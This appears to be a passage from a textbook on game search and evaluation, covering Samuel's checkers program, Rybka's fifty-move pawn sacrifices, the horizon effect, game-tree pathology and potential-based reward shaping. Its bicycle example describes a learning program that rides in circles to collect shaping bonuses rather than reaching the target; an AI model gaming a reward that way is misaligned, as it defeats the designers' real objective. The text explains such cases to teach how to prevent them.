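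A program with a perfectly accurate score can still fail to finish a won game. Suppose it has a king and queen against a lone king, and its score gives every won position the same value. Moves that bring checkmate closer then score no higher than moves that merely keep the position won, so the program may move its queen back and forth indefinitely. The won positions form a plateau like those in the last section.

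Shannon's exact function avoids this because his definition of a position includes the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. A player can claim a draw when that number reaches fifty, so as it rises, positions from which White can no longer force checkmate in time change from +1 to 0. A machine that always moves to a position worth +1 must therefore win eventually, although it may waste dozens of moves first. A score that depends only on the pieces on the board imposes no such deadline.

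Samuel's 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes how the problem arose in a program he wrote at IBM. One version learned by rote, saving each position that arose in play with its minimax value. If a later search three plies deep ended at a saved position, the stored value already reflected three more plies, so the search was in effect six plies deep. Two kings against one is a win in almost every arrangement. Once the program had stored these arrangements as wins, every path it examined led to a winning score, and it could not distinguish a direct route from one that wasted time.

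Samuel's remedy was to give the program what he called a sense of direction. Each time minimax passed a score back by one ply, the program reduced the size of that score by a small amount. Suppose a win is worth 100, a loss −100, and each ply takes off 1:

| Distance to the end | Winning line | Losing line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 plies | +97 | −97 |
| 9 plies | +91 | −91 |

The program still takes the highest value, so it chooses the quicker win when ahead and the slower loss when behind. The amount per ply has to be small, or a minor gain close at hand could outscore a distant win. Samuel warned against overlooking the idea, writing that several early attempts at machine learning had failed because they took no proper account of direction.

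### Learned weights and a fixed piece count

Shannon had suggested that a higher-level program might vary the weights and keep those that won the most games, but he did not think the methods then available were practical. Samuel had a second version of his checkers program adjust its own weights during play. The score was a sum of 16 weighted terms, chosen from 38 that Samuel had written, with a separate term for piece advantage.

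The program compared the score it had calculated directly from the board at its previous turn with the value that minimax returned from the current position by searching several plies ahead. Both measured what should have been nearly the same prospects. If the minimax value was higher, the formula had probably underrated the earlier position, so the program shifted weight towards the terms that had counted in its favour and away from those that had counted against it. If the minimax value was lower, it did the reverse. Over many moves, the direct score should come to resemble the minimax value.

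Samuel saw a logical difficulty in this, because the only measure of performance was the formula he was trying to improve. He relied on look-ahead to supply better information, since a crude formula does less harm when the program applies it further along the line of play. In a footnote he conceded that this argument contained a fallacy, because the program might keep only terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. A formula that counts squares returns the same number before and after every move. The look-ahead score therefore always matches the current position's score, and the program makes no corrections even though the formula has no connection with who is winning.

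This was one reason why Samuel kept piece advantage apart from the learned terms. The program calculated it separately, valued kings and ordinary pieces in the ratio of three to two, and could not change it. Piece advantage also defined the task. Samuel pointed out that if the programmer reversed its sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning could only make it better at that. Piece advantage is itself a stand-in for winning, because a player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent without a legal move, usually but not always by capturing every piece. The program checked whether a player had no legal moves outside the formula.

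Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who later developed the general theory of this kind of learning, thought Samuel's safeguard, a large fixed weight on piece advantage, was too weak. A sound method has to make the scores agree with one another and also anchor them to the true result, for instance by giving finished games a fixed value. Samuel's weight adjustments had no such anchor. The fixed weight makes a useless formula less likely, but the learned terms can still cancel it. If piece advantage counts for +8 per piece, and a learned term that rises and falls with the number of pieces gets a weight of −8, their sum is nearly constant.

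On this account, the program could get worse with practice, and sometimes it did. When it did badly for long enough, it set its largest learned weight to zero. Samuel thought the program had been stuck on a false peak, of the kind Minsky described, and that resetting the weight freed it. Sutton and Barto suggested another possibility, that it had settled on scores that agreed with one another but had little to do with winning.

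Their criticism fits the adjustment of the weights better than it fits the whole program, because one part of the program did use game results. Samuel had two copies play each other: Alpha, which changed its formula after every move, and Beta, which kept the same one throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted its formula. If Alpha failed three times, it received the jolt. Game results could therefore determine which formula survived, but they never adjusted a weight directly. Even this connection to winning was loose, because Samuel stopped unfinished games after 70 moves and had the program judge them by their final positions. In the second series of tests, a programming error also disabled adoption for part of the time.

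After the first 28 games of learning, human opponents called the program better than average, and it usually won quickly when it was a piece ahead. But it had not learned to win with two kings against one when the lone king stayed in the double corner, where it is hardest to trap.

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned position scores that were tied to the results of games. It was rewarded only for winning, so its scores for positions near the end of a game had to match real results, and its scores for earlier positions then adjusted towards those. It started with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves before one side won almost by accident. After about 300,000 games against itself, an early version with practically no built-in backgammon knowledge played about as well as the best previous programs.

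### Rybka and the fifty-move rule

In September 2007 two of the strongest chess programs, Rybka and Zappa, played a ten-game match in Mexico City. By about move 100 of the fourth game, Rybka had more material, but Zappa had a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the other side cannot break. Rybka's operator offered a draw, and Zappa's operator declined it, although Zappa had no winning chances either. Doggers, a chess journalist who was standing beside the board, asked on the spot why the offer had been declined, and he describes what followed in *What a way to win*.

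The players were approaching fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The operator knew that Rybka's program took this rule into account and scored the coming draw as 0.00. He also knew that it scored its own position above zero because of the extra material. The only way to prevent the draw was to give away a pawn. If the advantage was worth, say, +2 and the pawn cost 1, the comparison came out like this:

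| Rybka's choice | Score | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pawn | 0 | a certain draw |
| Give up the pawn | +1 | a worse position, with a risk of losing |

Minimax chooses the move with the higher score, so Rybka gave up the pawn. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, an online reference for chess programmers, it later gave up two more and lost after 180 moves. Zappa won the match 5½ to 4½, so a draw in this game would have tied it.

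The search worked correctly. It treated the 0, an exact value from the rules of chess, and the +1, an estimate from the piece count, as the same kind of number. If Rybka had scored the blocked position exactly, as 0, it would have had no reason to sacrifice material to keep the game going. This explanation comes from the operator rather than from a record of Rybka's calculations, but he acted on it before the sacrifice, and the program did what he expected.

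Human players exploited the same weakness deliberately. The best-known example is a three-minute game that the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura won against Rybka in 2008. According to Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Nakamura let the program gain space until the pawns were locked together, then gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka was then ahead in material but had no open lines for its rooks. When the fifty-move draw came near, it opened the position with a pawn move that was already a serious error, and Nakamura won in 271 moves. This is weaker evidence than the Mexico game because Rybka was very short of time when it made a further mistake, and Copeland, who watched such games live, calls his own memory "slightly shaky".

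More thinking time would not necessarily have helped. In *More on computers and humans*, Mackenzie (2008) describes a game against the program Fritz 7 in which he blundered away two rooks for two minor pieces but still drew after 192 moves, because the position had become blocked. He later gave one of the game's positions to Fritz 9 at full strength, and after fifteen minutes it still put White 2.6 pawns ahead, although Mackenzie could see no way for White to open a line for the rooks. Every position the search could reach had the same extra material, so searching deeper gave much the same score.

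Mackenzie thought that a programmer could add a test for completely blocked positions, but he doubted that this would solve the problem. The program would also need to recognise positions that are almost blocked, and it is hard to say how blocked a position must be before the test should apply. Doran and Michie made a similar repair to their sliding-tile formula, but this test would have to cover far more cases.

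### From Deep Blue to Stockfish

For half a century, programmers improved chess scores mainly by adding such cases. The most famous result was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu described its design in 2002. Its special-purpose chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated combinations of features, and gave each a value. The designers chose and tuned most of these features and values by hand. Shannon's formula has about a dozen quantities for each side, but both formulas add up features that people associated with winning, and both designs use minimax to choose a move based on the total.

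Stockfish, a free program that volunteers have developed since 2008, had one of the most refined hand-written evaluations ever made. Contributors who proposed a new term or weight had to show that it improved results, usually over many thousands of test games between the old version and the new one. Samuel's program similarly used Alpha's victories to choose Beta's formula.

In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network as an alternative way to score positions. The design, called NNUE, came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. Its input is the placement of the pieces, and it needs little computation to update after each move, so it can run inside a fast search. In the developers' test of 60,000 fast games against the version with the hand-written score, the new version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is 63 per cent of the available points, a gain of about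 93 on the Elo rating scale. In 40,000 games at a slower speed, the gain was about 89. Both versions used the same kind of minimax search, so the improvement came from the score.

Stockfish 12, released that September, kept both evaluations and used the older, hand-written one where the material was very uneven. By 2023 the program used the hand-written score only in positions that the material had nearly decided, where its speed mattered more than its inaccuracy. The developers removed it that July, which cut the program's code by about a quarter and, by their estimate, weakened its play by roughly 2 Elo points.

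### What a learned score measures

The first Stockfish network was trained on millions of positions, each with the score Stockfish had given it after a search of moderate depth using the hand-written formula. This is close to Samuel's scheme, in which a position's direct score was meant to come closer to the value found by looking further ahead. Such a network can improve on the formula because it condenses the result of a search into a single evaluation, but it also inherits some of the formula's preferences. If the formula overrated a fortress at every search depth, the training data would contain the same error. For later networks, the developers also used the results of games, and games played by another program, Leela Chess Zero.

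A programmer can easily make a score look like an estimate of the outcome by using an S-shaped function to turn an advantage of *v* pawns into a winning probability. This method appears in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Temporal Difference Learning*. One version, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*v*)), converts Shannon's +1, −7 and −6 into about 73, 0.1 and 0.25 per cent. The conversion keeps the scores in the same order, so in a game without dice, minimax picks the same move. To make the score track winning more closely, training has to change how the score ranks positions.

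Training a network on game results narrows the scoring gap. If games from a certain kind of blocked position keep ending in draws, the network will learn to score such positions near a draw, however many extra rooks one side has. Nobody has to write a rule for blocked positions or decide when it applies. The remaining errors depend on the training games. If those games contain few fortresses, or if the players often fail to hold them, the network is unlikely to learn to score fortresses correctly. A programmer could see from Shannon's formula that it omitted blocked pawns, but can't find a network's omissions by reading its weights.

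The estimate also assumes particular players. Since version 15.1, released in December 2022, Stockfish has displayed +1.00 for a position in which it has a 50 per cent chance of beating an equally strong opponent. In Shannon's formula, +1 meant an advantage of one pawn, and in his exact function it meant a certain win. A position that is drawn under perfect play has a true value of 0, but +1.00 can still be the right score on Stockfish's scale if one side often goes wrong in it. Stockfish's score is probably more useful to a player who wants to win the current game. A player who needs only a draw to win a match needs a different number, because the estimate does not take the match into account.

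A score that measures only the chance of winning also brings back the problem of the two kings. Leela Chess Zero learned by playing against itself and estimates the result of the game directly. It became known for aimless moves in won endings, where nearly every move left its winning chance close to 100 per cent. In 2020 its developers added an output that predicts how many moves remain, so that the search could favour shorter wins and longer losses. Samuel had subtracted a little from the score at each ply for the same purpose.

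## The horizon effect and errors in deeper search

Every practical evaluation function for chess makes mistakes, whether a person wrote it or a program learned it. The usual remedy is to search deeper before applying the function, and this has improved chess programs a great deal. But a depth limit also causes errors, and in some games minimax chooses worse moves the deeper it searches.

### A pawn to delay the loss of a bishop

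Suppose a black pawn attacks White's bishop, the bishop has no safe square, and Black will take it next move. White has a spare pawn that can advance and give check, and Black's best reply is to capture it. A program playing White scores a bishop as 3 and a pawn as 1, and it searches two plies (its own move and Black's reply).

```
White's move    Black's reply       score after 2 plies   score after 4 plies
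quiet move      takes the bishop            -3                    -3
pawn check      takes the pawn              -1                    -4
```

Black has to respond to the pawn check, so the bishop is still on the board when the search stops. Minimax selects the line scored −1 over the one scored −3, and the program gives up the pawn. On the next turn the bishop still has no safe square and White has no more checks, so Black takes the bishop and White has lost 4 points instead of 3.

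The comparison of −1 with −3 was correct, but the −1 was wrong because it counted a bishop that White was about to lose. A move that forces a reply delays the loss by two plies, and a loss beyond the depth limit does not affect the score. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this the **horizon effect** and traced it to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for ending the search.

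A four-ply search would choose correctly here. But if White had two pawns that could give check, a four-ply search would score the loss of both at −2, which is still better than −3, and White would end up losing 5 points. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind. In one of his examples, a program searching three plies cannot stop a pawn from trapping its bishop, so it offers a pawn to gain time and then gives up a rook for a bishop. Each of Rybka's pawn sacrifices against Zappa similarly postponed the fifty-move draw without improving the position.

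Berliner called this the negative horizon effect. In the positive form, the program rushes to make a gain before the search ends. Sometimes the gain is real but would have been larger later. In another of his positions, White has a bishop, a knight and a pawn close to promotion, and Black has a knight. With a three-ply search, the program advances the pawn at once, and Black gives up the knight for it. White is left with a bishop and knight against a bare king, which is a notoriously difficult win. Two preparatory bishop moves, which Black could not have prevented, would have secured a queen, but the promotion lay beyond the three-ply search.

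In other cases the gain does not exist. Berliner described a program whose evaluation function awards points for a knight on a strong central square, even when a black pawn can drive it away immediately. To get these points in a five-ply search, the program makes a committing exchange, first of pawns and then of rooks, so that the knight arrives on the fifth ply and Black's pawn move falls outside the search.

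### Quiescence search and extensions

**Quiescence search** is the usual way to follow Shannon's advice to score only quiet positions. At the depth limit, the program keeps examining captures and applies the evaluation function only when they run out. Captures are optional, so at each point the side to move may also accept the current score. If a queen takes a defended pawn on the last ply, a plain search scores the line at +1, while quiescence search includes the recapture of the queen and scores it at −8.

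The extra search does not save the pawn in the example above. After Black has taken the pawn, White is to move and has nothing to capture, so the search returns −1. That score would be reasonable if White had a move that kept the bishop, but White has none. A programmer could add checks, or moves that attack trapped pieces, to the extra search, but it runs at the end of every line, so it has to stay small.

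Quiescence search can even make a new delay look attractive. Suppose the spare pawn attacks Black's queen instead of the king. A plain two-ply search scores this move at −3, because Black can ignore the attack and take the bishop. Once the program also examines captures, it finds that Black would lose the queen by taking the bishop, so Black's best reply is to take the pawn with the queen. The line now scores −1, so the program gives up the pawn, which it had no reason to do with the plain search.

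**Selective extensions** follow some lines further than others. Richard Greenblatt's chess program of 1967 extended each new best line by two plies to check that its advantage lasted. With one pawn check available, the extension reveals the −4 and the program plays a quiet move. With two such checks, White can use the extra plies for the second one, so the line scores −2 and the program gives up the first pawn. Berliner pointed out that a two-ply extension can detect only threats that take one move.

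Another common rule is to leave a check and its reply out of the depth count. This works for any number of checks but not for the attack on the queen. Deep Blue's designers also extended lines in which one reply was much better than all the others. That would cover both delays, because Black has one good answer to each, but it would not cover a delaying move that allows two equally good answers.

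Searching long lines takes time, which a program can save by discarding other moves. According to *Computer Chess and Search*, the program Blitz originally used a local evaluation to discard some moves in every position, but the time saved was often not worth the risk. Its developers could switch to a less selective search when they moved it to a Cray supercomputer.

Each of these methods changes where the program stops searching, but a consequence can always lie just beyond that point unless the line ends in checkmate or a draw under the rules. Berliner concluded that programs built like those of his day could not be extended to play at master level, but he underestimated how much deeper search would help. Deep Blue beat the world champion with the same basic arrangement of a search, a quiescence search and a static score, presumably because it was fast enough to search so deeply that few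 of a human opponent's threats lay beyond its limit.

### How minimax compounds random errors

In the horizon effect, minimax steers the program towards positions whose scores are wrong for a particular reason. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently found that deeper search can make the results worse even when the errors in the scores are purely random. Nau called this **game-tree pathology**.

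Suppose an evaluation function labels every position "won" or "lost" for the program, and each label has a 0.1 chance of being wrong, independently of the others. To judge a position in which it has two moves, the program takes the maximum, so it labels the position won if either move leads to a position labelled won. The chance of error depends on what the two positions really are:

- If both are lost, the result is right only when both labels are right. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the error is 0.19.
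- If both are won, the result is wrong only when both labels are wrong, and the error is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
- If one is won and the other lost, the result is wrong only when the won position has a wrong label and the lost position has a right one. The error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

A single false "won" is enough to make a lost position look won, so the error for lost positions nearly doubles. This error grows quickly with the number of moves. With thirty moves, all losing, the chance that at least one is falsely labelled "won" is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent.

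When the opponent moves, the program takes the minimum and the problem is reversed. A position that is won whatever the opponent does will look lost if either label is falsely "lost". Consider a tree in which any player who can win has exactly one winning move out of two. Let *a* be the chance that a won position looks lost, and *b* the chance that a lost position looks won. Going up one level changes them as follows:

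```
program to move     a becomes a(1 - b)         b becomes 1 - (1 - b)²
opponent to move    a becomes 1 - (1 - a)²     b becomes b(1 - a)
```

If *a* and *b* both start at 0.1, the program's level changes them to 0.09 and 0.19, and the opponent's level then changes them to 0.172 and 0.173. Each error falls at one level and rises by more at the other.

The program finally has to choose between a winning move and a losing one, picking at random if they have the same label. It chooses correctly with probability 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2:

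| Depth in plies | Won position looks lost | Lost position looks won | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 17.3% | 82.8% |
| 5 | 26.4% | 27.1% | 73.2% |
| 7 | 34.8% | 37.8% | 63.7% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 48.1% | 56.7% |

A program that searches nine plies ahead in this tree does little better than chance, even though the labels at the ninth ply are as reliable as those at the first.

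Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved a general version of this. In his trees, a player who can win has *m* winning moves and *n* losing ones, and the evaluation function gives whole-number scores from 0 up to any fixed maximum. For almost every distribution of errors, and for all but finitely many values of *m* and *n*, the chance of a correct choice approaches *m*/(*m* + *n*) as the search deepens, which is the chance of picking a winning move at random. With greater depth, all the moves become increasingly likely to receive the same minimax value, and when they do, the program has no basis for choosing between them. The result applies only when the search stops before the end of the game, since a search that reaches the end makes no errors.

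Beal used a simple mathematical model to test whether minimax values are more trustworthy than the scores they come from, and found that they were slightly less trustworthy. He called the result "disappointing" in a comment that Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko quote in *Search versus Knowledge*.

### Pearl's game

These were abstract trees with invented errors. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the same behaviour in a playable game with a sensible evaluation function. Judea Pearl had designed the game to study search efficiency. Its board is a grid filled at random with ones and zeros. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, the other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square is left. If it holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. Nau gave each square a 0.382 chance of holding a 1, which keeps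 the game reasonably balanced at any size.

The evaluation function counts the ones left on the board. More ones make a win for the last player more likely, and the count becomes far more reliable as the board shrinks. Nau looked at positions in which one move wins and the other loses. A player who uses the count without any further search picks the winning move 59 per cent of the time with fifteen moves left and 95 per cent with three left. Over most of the range, however, a deeper search did not benefit from those better scores.

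Nau then built what he called incremental games, with the same board, moves, evaluation function and rule for winning. He changed only the way of filling the squares. He put +1 or −1 at random on every branch of the game tree, and a square received a 1 if the numbers on the path leading to it added up to more than zero. Positions that share most of a path therefore have similar prospects. These are the chances of choosing the right move with fourteen moves left, calculated for Pearl's game and estimated from 3,200 simulated incremental games:

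| Search depth | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

At thirteen plies the search determines the winner exactly, and the figure jumps to 100 per cent in both games. In Pearl's game, a player who can't search that far does best to look only one move ahead.

### Why chess programs gain from depth

Nau's comparison suggests that chess avoids pathology because neighbouring positions have related values. A single move changes little, so a strong position tends to lead to other strong ones. Beal reached the same explanation in 1982, as did Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams independently.

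To see this in the calculation above, suppose that all four positions two plies below a move have the same true value as the move itself. If they are won, the program's level reduces the error to 0.01 and the opponent's level raises it to 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. If they are lost, the program's level raises the error to 0.19 and the opponent's level reduces it to 0.19², or about 0.04. Both final errors are well below the original 0.1, because the four labels act as repeated measurements of the same value. The chance of a correct choice rises from 90 per cent to 97.

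Pearl agreed that strong enough relations between positions remove the pathology but doubted that chess has them, because a player can ruin almost any chess position with one bad move. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, provide some evidence for this. They used 20-ply Stockfish searches to judge who was winning in large samples of chess positions, and checked how many of the alternatives to a correct move would change the winner. In about 40 to 50 per cent of the positions, more than nine in ten alternatives did. These figures probably overstate how often a bad move ruins a position, because they ignore draws and use only the sign of Stockfish's score, so in a nearly level position a move that takes the score from slightly above zero to slightly below it counts as a change of winner.

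Pearl's own explanation was that games such as chess have many early endings, because a blunder can lead to checkmate long before the game would normally be over. The rules determine the value of a checkmate, so the program does not have to estimate it, and the values of the positions just above it become more certain too. In the two-move example with one won and one lost position, the error falls from 0.09 to zero if the won position is a checkmate, because the maximum is then "won" however the other position is labelled. A deeper search finds more of these endings.

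Lustrek, Gams and Bratko argued in *Why Minimax Works* (2005) that neither property is necessary, because the early models wrongly assumed a fixed chance of mistaking a win for a loss. Real evaluation functions give graded scores, which are most likely to be wrong about the winner when the position is close. A score that is seldom off by more than one pawn may misjudge who is winning when a player is half a pawn ahead, but will rarely do so when the lead is five pawns. Deeper searches reach more lopsided positions, so they make fewer mistakes about who is winning. *Is real-valued minimax pathological?* (2006), by the same three researchers, describes a model that uses real numbers for both the true values and the scores, and its deeper searches did not behave pathologically.

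For deeper search to help, the scores have to improve fast enough with depth. More grades are not enough by themselves, since Nau's 1980 theorem covers any number of them, and some improvement with depth is not enough either, since the scores in Pearl's game did improve. In the tree with one winning move out of two, a three-ply search matches the 90 per cent accuracy of a one-ply search only if the error at the third ply is about 5.4 per cent instead of 10. The error has to fall by nearly half with every two plies for the deeper search to do as well as the shallower one. In Pearl's game, the accuracy of the count rises only from 58.8 to 61.6 per cent between fifteen and thirteen moves from the end, which is too slow. It rises faster close to the end, and deeper search did tend to help there.

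Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues varied three of these conditions together in *Pathology in Minimax Searching* (2007). Pathology became more likely with more moves per position, and less likely with finer scores and more closely related positions. Sadikov and colleagues mention another condition from work by Günther Schrüfer and Ingo Althöfer. To avoid pathology, an evaluation function must almost never underestimate a position for the player about to move. This fits the case with an error of 0.19. Both of the program's moves lose, so the opponent, who moves next, is winning in both positions. If the score underestimates the opponent's position after either move, the program wrongly treats that move as a way to avoid losing.

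### A test on a real endgame

Sadikov and colleagues tested these ideas on the chess endgame of king and rook against king. A database gives the exact number of moves to checkmate for each of the endgame's 28,056 positions. They added random errors of a chosen size to these numbers, used the results as the evaluation function, and ran minimax to depths of up to 32 plies.

Searching deeper with minimax made the scores at best slightly more accurate when their initial errors were small, and less accurate when the errors were large. Yet this endgame has both related positions and many chances to blunder, since White can lose the rook within two moves. Sadikov and colleagues concluded that these two properties could not fully explain why minimax works.

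They found that most of the error was a shared bias that made positions in general look closer to mate than they were. This happened because White always picks the line that appears to lead to the quickest mate, so the search keeps errors that underestimate the distance to mate. But a shift that affects all moves about equally does not change which one ranks highest. After they subtracted the average shift, the remaining error fell sharply as the search went deeper.

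Deeper search also improved play when White used the corrupted scores against a perfect defence, starting from each of the 25,233 winning positions that were not already checkmate. With moderate errors, it brought White's wins closer to the shortest possible, up to a limit that depended on the size of the errors. When the typical error was five moves or more, White could not reliably force mate within fifty moves at any depth. As with Wilt and Ruml's heuristics for greedy search, the order of the scores mattered more than their accuracy, so measuring only accuracy can show a pathology that has no effect on the moves.

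### Pathology outside the models

In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) studied two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, and found situations in all three games where looking further ahead led to worse decisions. This pathology had long seemed to be a property of artificial games. The results concern particular situations and don't contradict the general experience that stronger chess programs search deeper.

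The 8-puzzle has no opponent, so alternating levels cannot be the whole cause. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005) gives a small example in which looking two steps ahead produces more errors than looking one step ahead (48.6 per cent against 46.1), although the heuristic is admissible and consistent. The result applies to programs that look a fixed distance ahead, commit to a step, and start again, using the heuristic as a substitute for the goal. It does not affect the guarantee for A\*, which continues until it reaches a goal.

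Games with hidden information add another source of error. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that one step of lookahead is enough when the values are exact, and that larger search trees usually help when the values are approximate, but are not guaranteed to. In *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022), the developers of a program for Pokémon battles describe the game's trees as pathological, a judgement they reached from studying games. For every extra turn, their program has to guess the opponent's choice, the hidden properties of the opponent's team and the outcome of random events, so the guesses accumulate with depth. Searching only the current turn was not workable either, so they had to compromise. The errors they describe come from forecasting the game inaccurately, and would do damage even if the program scored every position perfectly.

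Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, can also be pathological. This method adds one position to its tree at a time, values each move by the average of the results below it, and uses a formula to divide its effort between moves that look good and moves it has seldom tried. They generated games in which they could set how many of the alternatives to a correct move are mistakes. At the highest setting, every alternative is a mistake, as in the tree with one winning move out of two.

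In that tree, averaging loses information with depth even if every score is correct. One ply below the winning move, all positions are won, compared with half of those below the losing move. Three plies below, the shares are 75 and 62.5 per cent, and five plies below they are about 69 and 66. Both approach two thirds, so an average over many deep positions hardly distinguishes the two moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that the search is pathological in such games if it gives enough weight to seldom-tried moves. Their proof requires a weight of about 8,500 for a search of a thousand positions, whereas programs typically use a value near 1. The proof therefore has little bearing on ordinary settings, but they also found pathological behaviour in experiments on a range of these games.

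## Rewarding progress without changing the goal

A chess program relies on an approximate score because its search rarely reaches the end of the game. In other problems, the designer can keep the true objective and add a measure of progress to it. The added measure can then outweigh the objective. One way of adding it prevents this, however inaccurate the measure is.

The method comes from **reinforcement learning**, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and learns which actions maximise the total. That total is the objective, and there is no separate goal test to correct it. If the only reward comes at the goal, a program that starts by acting at random may never receive it. TD-Gammon could learn while being rewarded only for winning because even a backgammon game between random players eventually has a winner. Where accidental success is less likely,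 designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a target. A Danish article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), describes the balancing stage. The program received the bicycle's tilt, how that tilt was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how to lean, and its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. On average it fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

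Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded their program for riding a bicycle closer to the target and did not penalise it for moving away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres (their account, quoted in Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Part of each circle led towards the target and earned a reward, and the rest carried no penalty.

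A four-step loop, with numbers adapted from Klassen's example, is enough to show the problem. Every step has a reward of −1, except the step onto the target, which has a reward of 100. Each step towards the target also adds a bonus of 3.

```
step      distance to target    cost    bonus    reward
A to B        10 to 9            -1      +3        +2
B to C         9 to 8            -1      +3        +2
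C to D         8 to 9            -1       0        -1
D to A         9 to 10           -1       0        -1
one lap                          -4      +6        +2
```

A direct ride from A takes ten steps and earns 121, with nine steps at +2 and a last one at +103. A program that rides *n* laps first earns 121 + 2*n*. One more lap is always better, so no route that reaches the target is best. Raising the prize from 100 to a million would not help, because an extra lap would still add 2. Cutting the bonus to 1 would help here, since a lap would then lose 2, but only because steps are penalised. Without that penalty, any positive bonus would make each lap increase the total.

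A better repair is to subtract 3 for each step away from the target. The bonuses and penalties in a lap then cancel, so its total score is −4, the same as without bonuses.

### A bonus that cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a **potential function** Φ, which gives every state a number. When the program goes from state *s* to state *s'*, it receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus:

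```
F(s, s') = γΦ(s') - Φ(s)
```

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward received after *t* further steps is multiplied by γ^*t*, so with γ = 1 all rewards count equally. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Ng and colleagues proved that exactly the same policies are best with the bonus as without it, whatever numbers the designer chooses for Φ.

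The proof is short. Write down the discounted bonuses along a path that starts at *s0*:

```
first step      γΦ(s1)  -  Φ(s0)
second step     γ²Φ(s2) -  γΦ(s1)
third step      γ³Φ(s3) -  γ²Φ(s2)
total           γ³Φ(s3) -  Φ(s0)
```

The potential added when the program enters a state is subtracted when it leaves, so after *T* steps the total bonus is γ^*T*Φ(*sT*) − Φ(*s0*). If the path never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the path ends, the designer makes that term zero by giving the final state a potential of zero. In both cases the total bonus is −Φ(*s0*), which depends only on where the program started.

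Every path from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount. Averages over paths shift by that amount too, so the result holds when chance affects where an action leads. The difference in value between any two policies stays the same, so a policy that was nearly best remains nearly best.

Klassen gives another proof, based on a single decision. Let *Q(s, a)* be the largest expected total that the program can obtain after taking action *a* in state *s*. With the bonus, this value becomes *Q(s, a)* − Φ(*s*). Φ(*s*) is the same for every action in *s*, so the action with the highest value does not change.

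In the bicycle example, the potential can be −3 times the distance to the target, with γ = 1. The distance is zero at the target, so the potential there is already zero.

| Reward | Direct ride | Ride after *n* laps |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 91 | 91 − 4*n* |
| Bonus only for approaching | 121 | 121 + 2*n* |
| Potential-based bonus | 121 | 121 − 4*n* |

### Why other bonuses are risky

Ng and colleagues also showed that any bonus without this potential-based form changes the best policy in at least one task. The same point appears in lecture slides from Brown University (2024).

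When γ = 1, a bonus that is safe in every task must add up to zero around every loop. A bonus of +6 per lap does no harm in a task where each lap earns −10, but it makes circling worthwhile in a task where each lap earns −4. A bonus of −6 per lap wrongly discourages circling in a task where each lap earns +4. If the bonus adds up to zero around every loop, any two routes from one state to another carry the same total bonus, because the same return trip cancels either one. The designer can therefore define a potential Φ(*s*) as the total bonus on any route from a fixed starting state to *s*, and the bonus for each step is the potential of the new state minus that of the old one.

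The added reward must be a difference of potentials only if the designer wants a guarantee without knowing the task. A designer who knows the original reward could add a second copy of it, which doubles every total and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, although the copy is usually not a difference of potentials. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

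### A\* as Dijkstra's algorithm on new costs

The same cancellation explains how A\* can use a heuristic and still find the lowest-cost path. Dijkstra's algorithm finds lowest-cost paths without a heuristic by always exploring the open state with the lowest path cost so far. It never returns to an explored state, which is safe as long as no step has a negative cost.

Now replace the cost *c(s, t)* of each step from *s* to *t* with a new one:

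```
c'(s, t) = c(s, t) + h(t) - h(s)
```

Since a cost is a negative reward, this is a potential-based bonus with Φ = −*h* and γ = 1. Adding up the new costs from the start to some state *s* cancels all the estimates in between:

```
g'(s) = g(s) + h(s) - h(start) = f(s) - h(start)
```

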